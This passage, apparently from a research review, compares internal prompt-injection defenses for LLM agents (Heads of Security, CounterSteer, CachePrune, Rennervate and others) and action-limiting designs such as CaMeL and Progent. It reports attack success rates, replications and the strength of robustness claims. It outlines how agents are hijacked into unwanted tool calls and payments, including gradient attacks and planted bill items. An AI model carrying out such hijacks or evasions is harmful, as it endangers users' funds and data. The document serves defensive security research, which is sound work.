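| | Heads of Security | CounterSteer | ICON | AIR | CachePrune | Rennervate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Weights and exact gates | Weights and exact vector | Part of the task, no internals | Weights and defense | No defense-aware attacker on agents | Outputs or gradients of the whole system |
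| White-box attack through the defense | 90% | 2 of 52 tool hijacks | — | 2–23% | — | 0–5% |
| Black-box search | 3% | 17.5%; 13 of 18 parameter cases | 1.2%, not aimed at the defense | — | 30.5%; 17 of 18 parameter cases | 0–19% |
| Transfer | 10% | 0 of 12 | — | — | — | 0–7% |
| Human testers | Replayed texts only | Replayed texts only | — | — | — | — |
| Utility | 41.7% on AgentDyn, from 58.3% | 94% of undefended on AgentDojo | 53.8% under attack, from 43.1% | No test with tools | 89% of undefended on AgentDojo | No test with tools |
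| Code released | Yes, with models | Yes, with vectors | No | — | No | Yes |
| Test by outsiders | — | — | — | — | By Russinovich | — |

The Heads of Security and CounterSteer figures are for GPT-OSS-20B. The CachePrune figures come from Russinovich, who also reports that neither ICON nor CachePrune has public code.

A paper's results directly support robustness claims only for the settings they cover. AIR and Rennervate, for example, have no results with tools, so a claim that they protect agents is an extrapolation.

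The filled cells don't rank the defenses, because the attacks weren't equally thorough. Heads of Security looks by far the worst in the white-box row, but it also faced the most thorough attack. Shilov and colleagues measured 2% before they improved that attack, and at that figure it would look as strong as Rennervate. A high figure from a thorough test is more informative than a low one from a single run of GCG.

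A formula can also make a test look stronger than it was. Wang and colleagues describe the attacker of ICON as solving

min over δ of D(S ⊕ δ, S), subject to M(S ⊕ δ) = f

Here S is the normal record of the agent's work, δ is the injection, and S ⊕ δ is the record with the injection added. M is the agent, f is the tool call the attacker wants, and D measures how much the injection disrupts the agent's normal operation. If D compared attention patterns, the attack would target ICON's detector directly. In practice, the attack adapted only to the agent's responses.

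Readers should also check how closely the test attacks resemble the ones used to build the defense. In one of CounterSteer's test sets, 12 of the 52 cases differed from a template used in development only in letter case or a single space. Russinovich found this after the test, reported it and kept the cases in. The overlap seems to have done no harm, since on GLM-4.5-Air the only successful attack was among the other 40.

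### What happens when outsiders run the test

CachePrune is the only defense in the table with a known outside test, and Russinovich, who ran it, developed the rival defense CounterSteer. Russinovich first checked the CachePrune reimplementation in the original paper's setting. On poisoned tool records, CachePrune reduced successful tool hijacks from 70.0% to 46.3% and parameter manipulation from 64.7% to 39.7%. With CounterSteer, the rates on the same cases were 1.3% and 4.5%.

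Russinovich has an obvious interest in such a result, having developed a rival defense, CounterSteer. But the same comparison also includes a result that went against CounterSteer. SecAlign blocked all 91 tool hijacks and all 70 parameter attacks, beating CounterSteer on both kinds of attack. Including this result makes the rest of the comparison easier to believe.

Most other internal defenses have done worse when outsiders tested them. Attention Tracker separated attacks from harmless prompts almost perfectly in its developers' tests, but when Zhong and colleagues ran the official code on Llama-3-8B, it missed 19.5% of injections and flagged 14% of clean texts. Nasr and colleagues broke circuit breakers completely, and ASIDE left a reasoning model unable to use tools. These cases may exaggerate the problem, because researchers have more reason to publish a failure than a confirmation. Still,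 a developer's figures are probably closer to the best case than to the average.

Released code makes such tests easier to run and their results harder to dispute. Russinovich's release includes the model's output for every case and files that set out the plans for some of the tests in advance. An outsider can rescore the outputs without a GPU, but the only evidence that the plans came before the results is the developer's own logs.

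### Three kinds of claim

Papers use "robust" for at least three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A claim that **no attack was found within a stated budget** needs a threat model, a budget, several kinds of attack and enough cases to give a useful confidence interval. It also needs a control showing that the attacks work on the same model without the defense, because wording that works on one model can fail on another. On GPT-OSS-20B, injections worked better the more authority they claimed. But on undefended Gemma-4-31B, text that explicitly claimed to replace earlier instructions produced no parameter manipulation in 72 attempts, so a test using only those attempts couldn't show whether a defense prevents it. A better attack can still overturn a well-supported claim of this kind.

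**Attacks cost more.** Here the tester needs an attack that succeeds, both with and without the defense. For a success rate s, the increase in cost is

R(s) = (cost of reaching s with the defense) / (cost of reaching s without it)

For the attention gates, R(50%) is about 3. R(50%) can't be calculated for CounterSteer's white-box test because the attack's success rate never came near 50% with the defense on. R will be too high if the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense. The tester should state the success rate and what R measures, such as computation or emails, since a defense might triple the computation an attacker needs without increasing the number of emails.

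A claim that **a property is guaranteed by construction** needs a proof, a list of assumptions and a check that the software does what the proof describes. Two of the internal defenses have such guarantees, but only for harmless inputs. In Llama-3.3-70B, the gates change nothing if every token has the same label, and CounterSteer changes nothing if the input contains no tool result. Russinovich confirmed the CounterSteer guarantee on standard exams, where the output was identical with the defense on and off.

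No defense in the table guarantees that an injection will fail. Shilov and colleagues write that instruction–data separation "creates a hard trust boundary", which could easily be mistaken for a guarantee. The labels on the text are fixed, but the gates only reduce attention across the boundary, and their own white-box attack usually succeeded. Their discussion of limitations is more careful than that phrase.

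### Whether a higher price counts as security

Nasr and colleagues do not consider a defense secure if ordinary hardware can break it within a day, and the gates fail this standard. If a data-center GPU performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $3 an hour, reaching a 50% success rate on InjecAgent would take about 90 seconds and 8 cents per case without the gates, and five minutes and 25 cents with them. In cryptography, each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key, so a threefold increase is equivalent to adding about 1.6 bits, while modern ciphers typically use keys of at least 128 bits.

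Shilov and colleagues call their defense "one primitive in a broader defense", and Russinovich recommends combining CounterSteer with controls on where the values in a tool call come from. If two layered defenses each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, together they let through 1%. But if the same attacks beat both, the combination still lets through 10%, and an attacker who knows about both will look for those attacks. Russinovich has not tested the recommended combination, so nobody yet knows how much the added controls would help.

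Much of the disagreement is about whether the attacker's extra work happens in private or where the operator can see it. The gates triple the computation an attacker needs, but all of the extra computation is private, so the operator gets no extra chance to notice an attack. The increase is also small compared with the progress attackers can make, as the automated improvement of the attack on the gates showed.

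Nasr and colleagues therefore have the better argument on what to call secure. A threefold increase is a good reason to prefer a model with the gates to the same model without them, provided the gated model still does its work, but it doesn't justify letting the agent make payments that would have been too risky without the gates.

### Whether injections can be prevented at all

Shilov and colleagues cite *AI agents may always fall for prompt injections*, a May 2026 paper by Sahar Abdelnabi and Eugene Bagdasarian, alongside work on contextual integrity. In this theory of privacy, by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, the same flow of information can be proper in one setting and improper in another. Applied to agents, the idea is that whether a sentence is an injection depends on its context. For example, "Send the rent to this new account" is a legitimate notice if it comes from the landlord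 and an attack if it comes from a thief.

No defense can block an attack that looks identical to a legitimate message without also blocking the legitimate message. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the rent as described in the landlord's latest email. In one case, the landlord really has changed accounts. In the other, a thief has broken into the landlord's email account and sent an identical message. The agent reads the same text both times, so it pays with the same probability p, which is both its utility in the honest case and the attack success rate in the other. Gates, steering and fine-tuning can change p, but any change affects both measures equally.

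The argument is sound, but it doesn't justify the word "always". It assumes that the right action depends on something the agent can't observe. If the user asked only for a summary, sending money is wrong in both cases, and an agent that never does so loses nothing. The argument also doesn't apply when the agent gets information from outside the text, for example by checking a list of approved accounts or asking the user.

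CounterSteer's results partly fit this argument. Its remaining AgentDojo failures on GPT-OSS-20B all involved delegated authority, and Russinovich found that the internal signal CounterSteer suppresses is weak or absent when the user has authorized the content to give instructions. Merely mentioning instructions did not weaken the signal. But mild parameter manipulation also got past CounterSteer when the user had delegated nothing. The argument doesn't imply that those failures were inevitable, and SecAlign stopped nearly all of these attacks.

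Shilov and colleagues credit Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian with the further point that an agent should recognize injections as well as resist them. If some attacks will always get through, a warning gives the user a chance to intervene. The gates do badly by this standard because they made the agent less likely to flag an injection.

### Limiting what the agent can do

CaMeL and Progent are designed to control the model's actions even if an injection fools it. CaMeL has a model turn the user's request into a short program before any untrusted text arrives. An email can then supply values to the program but can't add steps to it, and CaMeL tracks where each value came from. Progent uses ordinary software, which an injection can't persuade, to check every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. A rule might allow email only to addresses that the user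 has mentioned.

These designs can support the third kind of claim, a guarantee by construction, which the internal defenses can't offer against injections. If the rule is right and the software has no bugs, no wording can make the agent send an email to another address. The rules may still be wrong, though, or may keep the agent from doing its job.

There is little evidence from adaptive attacks so far. In a small outside test on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, averaged over three runs. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a weak open model. A hand-written attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. This lower figure suggests that the adaptive attack was weak, so 4.2% is the better estimate of the risk. The test used one attack template and no gradient search.

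AutoDojo, a stronger black-box search, never succeeded against CaMeL in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. But CaMeL also reduced the agent's benign utility by more than half, and an agent that does less gives an attacker fewer opportunities.

Attacks through data remain a problem for both approaches. If a user asks the agent to pay everything on a bill, an attacker can add a false item to that bill without adding a step to CaMeL's program. Russinovich notes that developers of such systems explicitly exclude this attack from their goals. A newer system, ROPE, accepts a value for a sensitive argument only if it comes from the user or from a source the user named. This should stop an account number planted in an unrelated email. But it would seem to let the false item through, because the user named the bill. Limits on actions also don't prevent an injection from distorting a summary.

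Internal defenses could help with some of these attacks because they act on how the model processes the text and don't need task-specific rules. The two approaches fail in different cases, so combining them is more promising than combining two filters. Testing the combination would still require an attacker who knows about both.

### Rewriting one claim

The abstract of the Rennervate paper describes the defense as "transferable to unseen attacks and robust against adaptive adversaries". The experiments support something narrower:

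A 500-step gradient attack optimized a suffix against both Llama-2-7B and Rennervate's detector. It succeeded in 0% to 5% of cases across five sets of single-turn text tasks, compared with 93% to 99.5% without the defense. Black-box searches limited to 20 or 70 queries succeeded in 0% to 19% of cases across five models, compared with 94% to 100% without the defense. Static injections that combined unfamiliar tasks succeeded in up to 23.9% of cases. These results do not cover agents that use tools.

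This is a claim of the first kind, that attacks within a stated budget rarely succeeded. To extend it to Llama-3-8B, Zhong and colleagues would have to repeat the gradient attack on that model. To remove the last sentence, they would need to run the same attacks on a benchmark such as AgentDojo and report how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.
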